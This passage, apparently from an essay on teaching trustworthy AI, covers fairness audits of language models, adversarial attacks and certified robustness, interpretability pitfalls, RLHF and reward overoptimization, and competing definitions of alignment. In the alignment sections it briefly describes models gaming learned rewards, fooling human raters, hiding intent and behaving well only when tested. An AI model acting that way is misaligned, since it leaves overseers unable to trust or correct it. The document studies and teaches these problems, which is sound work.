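Boston University's homework combines proofs, programming and writing about social questions, a mix that fits this unit well. A good written question would give students the three-row table, ask them to choose a row for a particular court, and have them defend the choice to a person it makes worse off. The teacher can grade whether the figures are right and whether the answer addresses that person's complaint, but not which row the student chose.

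### When there is no single decision

Language models complicate this because most of their output is not a decision. When a chatbot writes a reference letter, there is no correct answer Y to compare it with, so there is no false positive rate and the identity does not apply. Boston University's reading list for its seven fairness classes includes nothing specifically about language models, which the course covers later, under interpretability and alignment. A teacher who wants to update the unit to cover them has to decide which definitions still apply.

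The same fairness definitions, and the conflicts between them, apply when a company uses a language model to sort people. But the instructions given to the model become part of the classifier. For example, Andrews and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to score the same syllabi in four roles, including an instructor and a department chair. The model gave markedly lower scores on some criteria, such as the accessibility of resources, when it played the chair. Students who audit a model that screens job applications should therefore repeat the audit with several wordings of the instructions, because an error rate measured with one wording may not hold for another.

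For open-ended text, individual fairness adapts best, because a language model already gives each prompt a set of probabilities over possible outputs. Students can write pairs of prompts that differ only in the person's name and compare the results:

1. Ask the model for 200 reference letters for a man's name and 200 for a woman's, with the same qualifications.
2. Remove the names and pronouns, then have readers mark whether each letter praises leadership.
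3. Compare the shares. If they are 60 percent and 45 percent, the gap is 15 points, with a margin of error of about 10.

The result is evidence against a claim that the model writes the same letters for both. Marking a letter is post-processing, which preserves this guarantee just as it preserves the privacy guarantee. So if the two sets of letters were within distance d of each other, the shares could differ by at most d. As in a privacy audit, a large gap can refute the claim but a small one can't confirm it. The letters might differ in a way that nobody marked.

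Students may want to use a second language model to mark the letters. This is quick, but the marks need checking. When Andrews and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for simple counts, it reported more syllabi than they had given it, and they verified the counts by hand. The marking model may also have the bias the students are looking for.

The exercise also raises the problem of choosing d again. For reference letters, a name should make no difference, so d = 0. For a question about a medicine's dose, the patient's sex may matter, so identical answers could be unfair. Before they run the test, students should write down which differences they would accept, because afterwards it is easy to find a reason for whatever gap appears.

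## Teaching robustness and interpretability

It helps to teach robustness before interpretability. In robustness, a teacher can state a condition on a model and have students prove or refute it. Explanations of a model are harder to test because they often look reasonable and there is usually no correct explanation to compare them with. Students who have studied robustness first know what a good test looks like and can ask what would show an explanation to be wrong.

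### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. Finding one is the attacker's half of the robust training formula in the optimization plan. Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), write it with a set S of permitted changes:

maximise L(θ; x + δ, y) over every δ in S

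For images, S usually contains every δ that changes no pixel value by more than ε.

Students can work out the worst small change to an input by hand for a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If each value can change by at most ε, the worst change moves every value by ε in the direction that lowers the score, so the score falls by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes. A standard photograph for an image classifier has 150,528 input values. If every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, the score falls by about 5.9. Nobody would see the difference in the photograph, but the tiny changes add up because they all lower the score.

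A neural network has no such formula, so the attacker has to search for a change that raises the loss. In projected gradient descent (PGD), the attacker starts from a random allowed change, computes which direction raises the loss, takes a small step in that direction, cuts any pixel change larger than ε back to ε, and repeats. Adversarial training runs this attack inside the training loop and updates the model on the attacked images.

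A failed attack is weak evidence that a network is robust. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a network that still recognized a handwritten eight after 200 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) with 10 random restarts. An exhaustive search then found a change within the same limit that made the network classify the eight as a two. Many published defences have also failed against stronger attacks.

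### Certification with intervals

Certification replaces the search with a proof. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, is the box of intervals from the program-verification plan. It takes only about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

In a simple example, a neuron computes z = 2x₁ − x₂ − 1, and the model outputs yes if z is positive. The input is (3, 1), and the attacker may change each input value by up to ε = 1.

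1. x₁ lies between 2 and 4, and x₂ between 0 and 2.
2. At the centre of these ranges, z = 6 − 1 − 1 = 4.
3. The most z can move is the sum of the weights' sizes times ε, or (2 + 1) × 1 = 3.
4. z therefore lies between 1 and 7, and the answer is yes for every allowed input.

With ε = 2 the range is −2 to 10, so the proof fails. It should fail, because the input (1, 3) gives −2. For a single neuron like this one, the interval is exact.

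Adding a layer makes interval arithmetic loose. Suppose two neurons compute a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂, and the output is a − b + 1. With ε = 1 again, a lies between 2 and 6 and b between 0 and 4. ReLU, the usual activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it changes nothing here. Interval arithmetic puts the output between 2 − 4 + 1 = −1 and 6 − 0 + 1 = 7, which gives no certificate. But a − b + 1 equals 2x₂ + 1, which is never below 1, so the model is robust. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats a and b as independent, although both depend on x₁. The output could reach −1 only if a were 2 and b were 4 at the same time, which would require x₁ to be both 2 and 4.

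The rest of a certification unit mostly covers ways to fix the looseness of interval bounds, which ignore the relationships between neurons. Zonotope and DeepPoly shapes keep some of these relationships, and mixed-integer linear programming gives exact answers but can take far too long. Another solution is to train the network so that interval bounds work better on it. Gowal and colleagues put the interval bound into the training loss, raised ε slowly from zero, and found that networks adapted until the bound became fairly tight. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, this reduced the verified error (the share of images for which a correct answer could not be certified) from 78 to 68 percent at ε = 8/255.

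### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works for a network of any design, because it needs only the labels that the network gives to noisy copies of the input. The smoothed model returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the top label has probability p under normal noise with standard deviation σ, the answer cannot change within the radius

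R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area below it. The radius is the ordinary straight-line distance between two images. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64. With p = 0.99 it is about 1.16.

The proof sketch suits a lecture. Among all the classifiers that give the top label with probability p, the one most vulnerable to a shift has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. Shifting the input by a distance d lowers that classifier's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than R. The bound is tight, so nobody can certify a larger radius from p and σ alone. An earlier proof of a weaker bound used inequalities from differential privacy, because noise can hide a small change to a picture much as it hides one person's record.

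Nobody can compute p exactly, so the certificate depends on sampling. If 100 noisy copies all get the same label, p is at least 0.933 with 99.9 percent confidence, and the radius is 0.75. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius is about 1.9. Students should work through this calculation, because many will otherwise put the observed 100 percent into the formula and get an infinite radius.

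### How far certificates reach now

The other main approach to large images uses a Lipschitz bound, a limit K on how fast the output can change as the input changes. A two-class model with score f(x) then gives the same answer for every input within a radius of |f(x)|/K around x. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds networks of one and two billion parameters in which no layer increases the distance between two inputs, so K = 1. The table compares the larger network with Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. A radius of 1 covers changing one pixel value across its full range, or 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255 each.

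| Method | Radius | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, 2019 | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Smoothing, 2019 | 1 | 57% | 37% |
| Smoothing, 2019 | 2 | 57% | 19% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

LipNeXt certifies fewer images at radius 1 than smoothing did seven years earlier, but its guarantee doesn't rely on sampling and it can make predictions without noisy copies of the image. Smoothing has also improved. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that the best ImageNet certificates still come from methods that first clean the noisy image with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, but these methods take 9 to 12 times as long as the paper's own.

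Exact and near-exact verifiers handle networks far smaller than the models students use every day. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 sets of test problems. The largest network has 138 million parameters, and some of the problems for it concern a change to a single pixel. The two vision transformers have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and classify about 60 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

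Verifiers can also be wrong. One of the competition's benchmarks contains only false properties, with counterexamples that standard attacks struggle to find, so a tool that claims to have proved one probably has a bug. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. The organizers also found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another because of rounding. A teacher can copy this benchmark by including a few networks with planted failures in the verification assignment.

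### Attacks on language models

Language models have no agreed set S of allowed changes. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain why the definition used for images does not apply. Replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog is not an interesting attack on an image classifier, so researchers limit the attacker to changes that leave the picture looking the same. But a chatbot should never give dangerous instructions, whatever the user typed, so there is no original input that an attack must stay close to. The attacker may write any text, and can sometimes alter the model's weights too.

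Success is also hard to define. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) points out that an evaluator has to compare whole distributions of possible responses, not single outputs. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and Rando and colleagues note that some judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack. A defence that filters outputs much as the judge does can score almost perfectly and still miss the same cases the judge misses.

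Most certified defences cannot guarantee anything without a bound on the attacker. One partial exception is a benchmark in the verification competition that turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers and encloses its reworded versions in a box. The verifier checks that a small classifier gives the same label everywhere in the box. The certificate covers the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, but not the language model that produced the numbers. A rewording that nobody thought of may also fall outside the box.

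Students can learn to write a testable claim about robustness. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a formal definition needs the possible inputs, the possible outputs, the attacks allowed, the attacker's goals and the consequences of success. A class could specify these for a shop's chatbot and write a claim like "none of these 50 rewordings makes it approve a refund above $100", which is much narrower than "the chatbot is safe" but can be checked.

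### Distribution shift and uncertainty

Models also fail when nobody attacks them. The University of Pennsylvania teaches two kinds of distribution shift after its robustness lectures. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relationship between input and answer stays the same, as when a hospital starts to see older patients. In label shift, some answers become more or less common, but the kinds of input that go with each answer stay the same.

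Rescaling a model's predicted odds corrects for label shift. Suppose 10 percent of the patients in a model's training data had a disease, and a clinic where 30 percent have it starts using the model. If the model gives a patient a 50 percent probability of disease, the odds are 1 to 1. The clinic multiplies these odds by (0.3/0.1)/(0.7/0.9), or about 3.9, which raises the probability to 79 percent.

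That correction assumes that the scores are calibrated, as in the fairness unit, but for all patients together instead of within each group.

Conformal prediction turns any model's scores into a set of answers with a guarantee. With 99 held-out examples and a target of 90 percent:

1. For each example, subtract the probability the model gave to the correct label from 1.
2. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.7.
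3. For a new input, return every label with a probability of at least 0.3.

A conformal prediction set built for 90 percent coverage contains the correct label at least 90 percent of the time. The proof is short. If a new example comes from the same source as 99 calibration examples, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the lowest 90 with probability 90 percent. Distribution shift breaks the assumption that the examples come from the same source. The guarantee is also an average, so it can hold when the set contains the correct label for 95 percent of a group that makes up four-fifths of the population and for only 70 percent of everyone else.

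### Why robustness fills so many weeks

Robustness and attacks take up more than a third of the sessions in the published schedules counted earlier, partly because the definitions are clear and a grader can run a student's attack or check a student's interval in minutes. ETH Zurich publishes exercise sheets with solutions for all five of its sessions from attacks to smoothing. Teachers can also follow a natural sequence through more than a decade of papers, since each certification method repairs a weakness in a simpler one. UIUC's 2022 course followed this sequence, covering boxes, zonotopes, DeepPoly and exact methods, and ended with one session on explanations.

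That is too much certification for a combined course. The loose interval example and the smoothing formula contain most of the ideas, and two sessions can cover both. The later methods matter mainly to students who will build verifiers, and dropping them could free weeks for interpretability or fairness.

### LIME and Shapley values

Most courses start interpretability with methods that divide the credit for one prediction among the input features. Suppose a lender's model uses income and savings, and we can hide either feature, in practice by replacing it with a typical value. An applicant's score is 0 with both features hidden, 10 with only income visible, 20 with only savings visible, and 50 with both visible.

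The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages what a feature adds over every order in which the features could arrive. If income alone adds 10 points, savings alone adds 20 and both together add 50, then income adds 10 when it comes first and 30 when it comes second, so its share is 20. Savings adds 20 or 40, so its share is 30. The shares add up to 50, and each includes half of the extra 20 points that come from having both features. Exact calculation soon becomes slow, since 20 features have more than a million combinations, and the SHAP toolkit usually approximates instead.

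LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains a model's score for one input by fitting a linear formula to the model's scores on altered copies of that input, with more weight on copies close to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. If all four combinations in the loan example count equally, the coefficients are 20 and 30, the same as the Shapley values. If the copy with both features hidden gets almost no weight because it is so far from the original, the coefficients approach 30 and 40. The model is the same in both cases, so the explanations differ only because the analyst defined "close" differently.

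Different models can have the same Shapley values. A second model, which gives scores of 0, 20, 30 and 50, also has Shapley values of 20 and 30, but in that model the effects of income and savings simply add up. Students can calculate these values correctly and still be unable to tell which of the two models they have.

### Explanations that barely depend on the model

For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered most. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a simple test that replaces the model's learned weights with random ones and checks whether the map changes. The map should change. In a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for example, the weights are the explanation, so new weights mean a new explanation. A second test trains the model on randomly shuffled labels. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two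 of the tested methods fully passed. Others produced sensible outlines of a handwritten zero for a network that could do no better than guess.

According to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), Yona and colleagues argued that the test's result depends on the images used, and built a new version from pictures with several objects or parts of objects. Some methods that had failed the original checks, such as guided backpropagation, passed the new version. The dispute makes a good seminar topic because students have to decide what each test would show before they see which methods pass.

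Scores for explanations need scrutiny too. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) examines measures of how well a short text describes what a neuron responds to. Many common measures gave the same score even after massive changes to the concept labels.

### Looking inside the network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the computation inside a network instead of scoring how much each input contributed to its output. They train small classifiers on the network's internal values to see what information they contain (probes), break those values into simpler features (sparse autoencoders), or switch off parts of the network to find the ones that produce a behaviour (circuits). *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, reports that current research covers only toy models or small fragments of larger ones and has no accepted measures for judging an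 explanation.

Probes, like saliency maps, can produce false findings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and got apparently significant brain activity from the standard analysis. The paper describes a similar test on a copy of the language model BERT whose weights were all set at random. A probe on the model's internal values for 300 sentences from film reviews could still predict, to some extent, whether a review was positive. This was probably because the internal values still reflected which words each sentence contained, even though the network had learned nothing about reviews.

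One remedy is to report every result beside the same result for a network with random weights. If a probe is right 85 percent of the time on the trained model and 70 percent on the random one, training accounts for at most 15 points. Even that difference shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Switching off part of the model gives better evidence of use, but networks often have several routes to the same output, so a part can matter even if removing it changes nothing.

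*Pando* (2026) addresses the lack of ground-truth explanations by testing interpretability tools on models whose behaviour follows a known decision tree. It scores each tool by how well it helps predict what the model will do, and compares this with questioning the model directly. Without this comparison, a tool could get credit for information that a few prompts would have revealed.

### What an exam can ask

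A teacher can't mark "explain why the model did this" if nobody knows the answer. Several narrower tasks are possible.

| Task | What the teacher can mark | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate Shapley values from a table of scores | The arithmetic, and whether the shares add up | Whether the shares describe how the model works |
| Run a method on a trained and a random network | The comparison and the conclusion | Whether a method that passes is accurate |
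| Predict the model's outputs on new inputs from an explanation | The predictions, compared with those of students who had no explanation | Behaviour on other kinds of input |
| Recover a rule the teacher trained into a small network | The rule | Whether the method works on larger models |
| Find two explanations that fit equally well | Whether both fit, and an experiment that would separate them | Whether a third also fits |

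For the fourth task, the teacher should check that the network learned the rule. Eight yes-or-no features give only 256 possible inputs, so a short program can test them all.

The prediction task can use the loan example. Students who know only that the shares are 20 and 30 would predict a score of 20 from income alone and 30 from savings alone, but the model gives 10 and 20. A student who also reports that the two features together add an extra 20 points can predict all four scores correctly and deserves more marks.

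## Teaching alignment without an agreed definition

Exams on alignment are even harder to mark than exams on explanations, where teachers rarely know the correct answer, because people disagree about what an aligned system would do. Most courses avoid this disagreement by teaching the methods companies use to train chatbots. These methods have exact formulas, though no exact formula defines their goal.

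The University of Pennsylvania spends one lecture on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards, then one on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and one on "Direct Policy Optimization", presumably direct preference optimization. A course poster, *Trustworthy AI for Large Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), lists RLHF and Constitutional AI, a way of training on written principles, among the methods students implement. *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes a seven-week course at Shibaura Institute of Technology in Japan that has group discussions instead of coding. Two of its weeks cover outer alignment (choosing the right objective), inner alignment (whether the trained system adopts that objective) and the evaluation of finished systems. RPI asks students for the "operational measurement" of alignment.

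### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF starts with a language model that already follows instructions reasonably well.

1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. The developer collects thousands of these comparisons.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r. The developer assumes that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), and adjusts the network until this formula fits their choices.
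3. The developer adjusts the language model to maximise its average score minus a penalty, λ × KL(π‖π₀). Here π₀ gives the original model's probability of writing each answer, π gives the new model's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Under the formula in step 2, a one-point gap between two answers means a 73 percent chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring one. A two-point gap means 88 percent, and no gap means 50 percent. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change these percentages, and a score of 4 has no meaning on its own.

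KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, one of the f-divergences in McMaster's course. It averages ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers y that the new model writes. It is zero if the two models are identical, and it grows as the new model more often writes answers that the original rarely wrote. The penalty matters because the reward model was trained on the original model's answers and may score unfamiliar ones inaccurately.

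The best model under this penalty writes each answer y with probability proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/λ). If the original model writes A and B equally often and A scores one point more, the new model writes A 73 percent of the time with λ = 1, 88 percent of the time with λ = 0.5, and almost always with λ = 0.1.

Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model. Rearranging the last formula gives r(y) = λ ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Substituting this into the preference formula cancels the constant:

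P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−λ[ln(π(A)/π₀(A)) − ln(π(B)/π₀(B))]))

The developer then trains the language model itself until this formula fits people's choices. Students can check their understanding by changing λ. To represent a 73 percent preference for A over B, the model must multiply the odds of A against B by 2.7 when λ = 1 and by about 22,000 when λ = 0.1. The same comparisons therefore change the model much more when the penalty is weak.

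Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, replaces most of the human comparisons with written principles. The model drafts an answer, criticises it using a principle, and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices train a reward model as in step 2. Anyone can read and dispute the principles, but in practice the judging model's interpretation determines how they are applied.

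### When the learned reward rises and quality falls

A reward model only estimates what people want, so a developer can optimize against it too much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a six-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the real quality. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimized language models against the smaller ones. As optimization continued, real quality rose and then fell, while the smaller reward models' scores kept climbing.

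The easiest version to teach is best-of-n sampling, in which the developer generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. The drift from the original model is KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of KL, Gao and colleagues found that real quality follows

R = d(α − βd)

where α sets how fast quality improves at first and β sets how fast the damage grows. They chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000, and then tested it with n up to 60,000.

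The table uses α = 1 and β = 0.25, round numbers chosen for teaching rather than measured. It also sets the learned reward equal to d, which simplifies the experimental results, where the reward was roughly linear in d.

| Answers to choose from, n | KL | Learned reward | Real quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
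| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

A developer who saw only the learned reward would choose n = 60,000 and lose a third of the improvement available at n = 148. Students can find the peak by setting the derivative of R to zero, which gives d = α/(2β) = 2.

Suppose people compare answers of 50 to 300 words and usually prefer the longer one. The reward model learns that longer is better, and optimization then produces 1,200-word answers because the reward keeps rising with length even after readers lose patience. In other experiments, Gao and colleagues saw models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

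The penalty in step 3 helped less than students might expect. In these experiments it had the same effect on real quality as stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on the settings. Direct methods, which don't use a reward model, can also over-optimize. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found the same rise and fall in these methods.

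Collecting more comparisons helps, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people, trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and recorded the highest real quality each one allowed. This peak grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For their smallest reward model, this curve fitted the data far better than one proportional to √M, but hardly better than one proportional to log M. All three curves flatten, the two logarithmic ones much sooner. The growth kept the same shape when the researchers added enough noise to reverse about a third of the labels.

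They also prove an upper limit on the gain:

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of real quality among possible answers, K is the permitted drift, and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. If p = 1 and K is large, raising M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit by only 37 percent. Allowing K to grow much beyond log(pM) gains nothing and risks over-optimization, so log(pM) is roughly the most drift the data can support.

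Neither experiment involved human judges, so neither accounts for the possibility that judges can be fooled. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A person who falls for this gives it a good rating, and more comparisons of the same kind would only reinforce the trick. Research from 2025, cited by Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, suggests that training a model to make its written reasoning look acceptable can similarly leave bad behaviour in place and teach the model to hide its intent.

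### A comparison with differential privacy

Students who have finished the privacy unit already know what a strong guarantee looks like, and can compare preference training with it.

| Question | Differential privacy | Alignment by preference training |
|---|---|---|
| What does the claim cover? | Every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set of outputs | The average over prompts like those in training |
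| Who might break it? | Anyone who sees the output, whatever else they know | Users, unfamiliar situations or the model itself |
| What happens when systems combine? | Privacy losses add up | No general rule |
| What can an audit refute? | A stated ε | A specific claim about behaviour, but not the word "aligned" |
| What is a proof about? | The algorithm and its random noise | An assumed measure of what people want |

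The most important difference is coverage. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that alignment researchers have to show what a system cannot be made to do, which is a claim about the worst case. RLHF maximises an average, so it can leave rare failures in place. If a tester tries 3,000 prompts and finds no failures, the failure rate is below about one in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence. A service that answers a million similar prompts a day could still fail about 1,000 times a day. The estimate also does not apply to attackers, because they choose their prompts deliberately.

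The attackers also differ, since an attacker in differential privacy studies an output the algorithm has already produced, while a chatbot's attacker writes the input and can try again after each refusal. The model may also behave well only when it detects a test, and ordinary testing cannot easily rule this out. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) concludes that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions of use.

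Combining systems is a good exercise because students can compare it with the repeated cheating survey, where two answers with ε = 1.1 have a combined ε of 2.2. If two chatbots each refuse to give a complete recipe for a poison but will explain any single step that looks harmless, a user can get half of the steps from each. Both chatbots pass their own tests, but no formula gives the risk of using them together.

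An audit of a chatbot can refute a precise claim, such as a limit on the refunds it will approve, but not the claim that "this model is aligned" until someone says which outputs would count against it. The privacy auditors who tested the claimed ε of 0.21 did not have this problem, because the definition of differential privacy sets how many correct guesses are too many.

Existing proofs about alignment assume a way to tell what is aligned, which is the hardest part of the problem. *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020) defines an (ε, δ)-aligned training objective, using the same two letters as differential privacy. The definition relies on an "alignment verifier", a function that returns 1 if a sequence of events is aligned with human interests and 0 if it is not. The mathematics is manageable given such a function, but nobody knows how to write one.

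*Privacy Without Regret* (2026) is a good reading for this point. It gives a differential privacy guarantee for the data that trained a reward model, and its alignment results bound regret, meaning how far the system's answers fall short of a comparison model's under a true reward function r*. The privacy guarantee requires no assumption about the people in the data, but the regret bound assumes that r* exists, and nobody can observe r*. Students who search for privacy and alignment together will also find *Free Gap Information from the Differentially Private Sparse Vector and Noisy Max* (2019), which uses "alignment" in an unrelated sense, for matching the random noise in two runs of a private algorithm so that both give the same output.

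### Four candidate definitions

Jha and colleagues describe three ideals that researchers all call alignment: doing tasks reliably, avoiding harmful social effects, and never pursuing aims that people would not want, including taking control. They argue that these ideals can conflict. For example, a model that makes fewer factual mistakes spreads less misinformation, but it may also be better at deceiving its overseers if it has bad aims. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) includes robustness and interpretability among the objectives of alignment, but a combined course already teaches both in separate units. Teachers therefore have to choose a narrower definition, and four are worth comparing.

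**Doing what people intend.** *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reports that much current research uses the working definition "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". The definition refers to behaviour because scientists do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have. The main objection is that a system can do what its builder intended and still cause harm, as when a recommender system maximises clicks and leaves its users addicted. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) warns that treating intended behaviour as safe behaviour lets builders avoid responsibility for safety. A reasonable reply is that alignment need not cover everything people want from a system, so a company can check safety separately. This works only if teachers make that separation clear and specify whether the intentions are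 the developer's or the user's.

**Following a written specification.** An auditor can check a system against a written specification, but the specification can have loopholes. For example, a rule that a chatbot must never give medical advice would stop it from telling someone to call an ambulance. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (2025) argues that alignment should mean whatever people ordinarily mean by it, and that a superintelligent system could work this out from human writing better than any individual could. This avoids the loopholes, but people would have no independent way to check the system's interpretation. It is more practical to revise the specification when someone finds a loophole, as legislators do with laws.

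**Matching human preferences.** This definition is the closest to RLHF. The best objection to it is the robotic hand example, which shows that people can prefer behavior that only looks right. One response is to collect new human comparisons as the model changes. Gao and colleagues calculate that this should reduce over-optimization under some simplifying assumptions, but it does not help when the judges are fooled.

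Some preferences also cannot be represented as scores, which students can show in a few lines. Suppose three people rank three answers in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. By symmetry, the best-fitting reward model scores all three answers equally and predicts a 50 percent preference for each pair, although the true figure is 67 percent. Jha and colleagues use the similar term "preference alignment" differently, to describe an AI system whose own preference-like states are desirable by some standard.

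*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes the definition closest in spirit to differential privacy. Under this definition, an AI system needs a world model, which describes how its actions affect the world, a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier, which proves a limit on how often the system violates the specification. These parts fit co-author Jeannette Wing's statement E, M ⊨ P, where E is the world model, M the AI system and P the specification. The verifier supplies the proof.

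Critics doubt that anyone can build the world model. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything close to a complete set of symbolic rules, and that a prover would also need accurate data about starting conditions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that one proposal would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

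Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, that lower bound is only 37 percent, so long tasks need a very accurate model. They also argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs makes them explicit. Martinez Suñe, answering Dickson, adds that the approach does not promise a failure rate of zero.

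The argument about open assumptions is persuasive, but it doesn't make the proofs possible. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do and requiring the proof to cover all of it. This works for a delivery robot. If people move at most two metres a second, and the robot needs one second and one metre to stop, then a robot that brakes whenever someone comes within four metres will stop before hitting anyone. But a person who reads a chatbot's advice might believe or do almost anything. Covering every possible reaction would make nearly every proof fail, much as a loose interval does in the robustness unit. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post that answers Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds, asks how anyone would model human psychology this way. The definition therefore suits narrow machines now but is hardly suited to general chatbots.

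### Whether the subject is ready for a technical course

Some teachers would leave alignment out until it has a definition, because every other unit gives students a condition to test, even if fairness gives them several that conflict. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists "alignment" among key terms that often lack precise, consistent definitions, so two students who use the word differently could give contradictory answers that are both correct. Students may also mistake the formulas of RLHF for a definition of alignment, but those formulas only describe how to fit a model to a set of choices.

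The opposing view is that students should see how a field arrives at a definition. Privacy researchers used k-anonymity before differential privacy, and learned from its failures, as when the two hospital tables together revealed Alice's illness. Students who follow that history learn that a sensible-looking definition can fail, and that a good counterexample shows what the next definition has to fix.

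The comparison with privacy has a limit. Everyone agreed that exposing Alice's illness was a failure, even before anyone had the right definition. Alignment has some cases like this, such as the robotic hand, but in others people disagree about what counts as failure. Jha and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that flatters a user who believes a pseudoscientific theory. Training it to contradict him would correct an error but also give AI companies more power over what people believe. More research may not settle such disagreements, so alignment may end up with several competing definitions, as fairness has.

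The case for teaching the subject is still stronger, provided the teacher grades only what has a checkable answer. RLHF, direct preference optimization and the over-optimization curve all qualify, and they fit in one long session. A second session can use the definitions in an exercise:

1. One student writes a definition in a sentence, such as "an aligned assistant does whatever its user asks".
2. Another describes a system that satisfies it and that nobody would want, such as an assistant that writes a convincing fraudulent email on request.
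3. The first student repairs the definition, perhaps by adding "unless the request could cause harm".
4. The second looks for a new counterexample, such as an assistant that refuses to explain how to sharpen a kitchen knife.

The teacher can mark whether each counterexample really satisfies the definition as written, and whether each repair deals with it.

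## Deciding where catastrophic risk belongs

A course may teach alignment without covering catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of a society or larger, including harm from AI systems that escape human control. A teacher could cover it in an alignment unit, organize all the other properties under alignment, discuss the scale of harm in every unit, or leave it to a separate course. The choice affects how many weeks remain for the other properties.

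### Alignment as one unit or as the whole list

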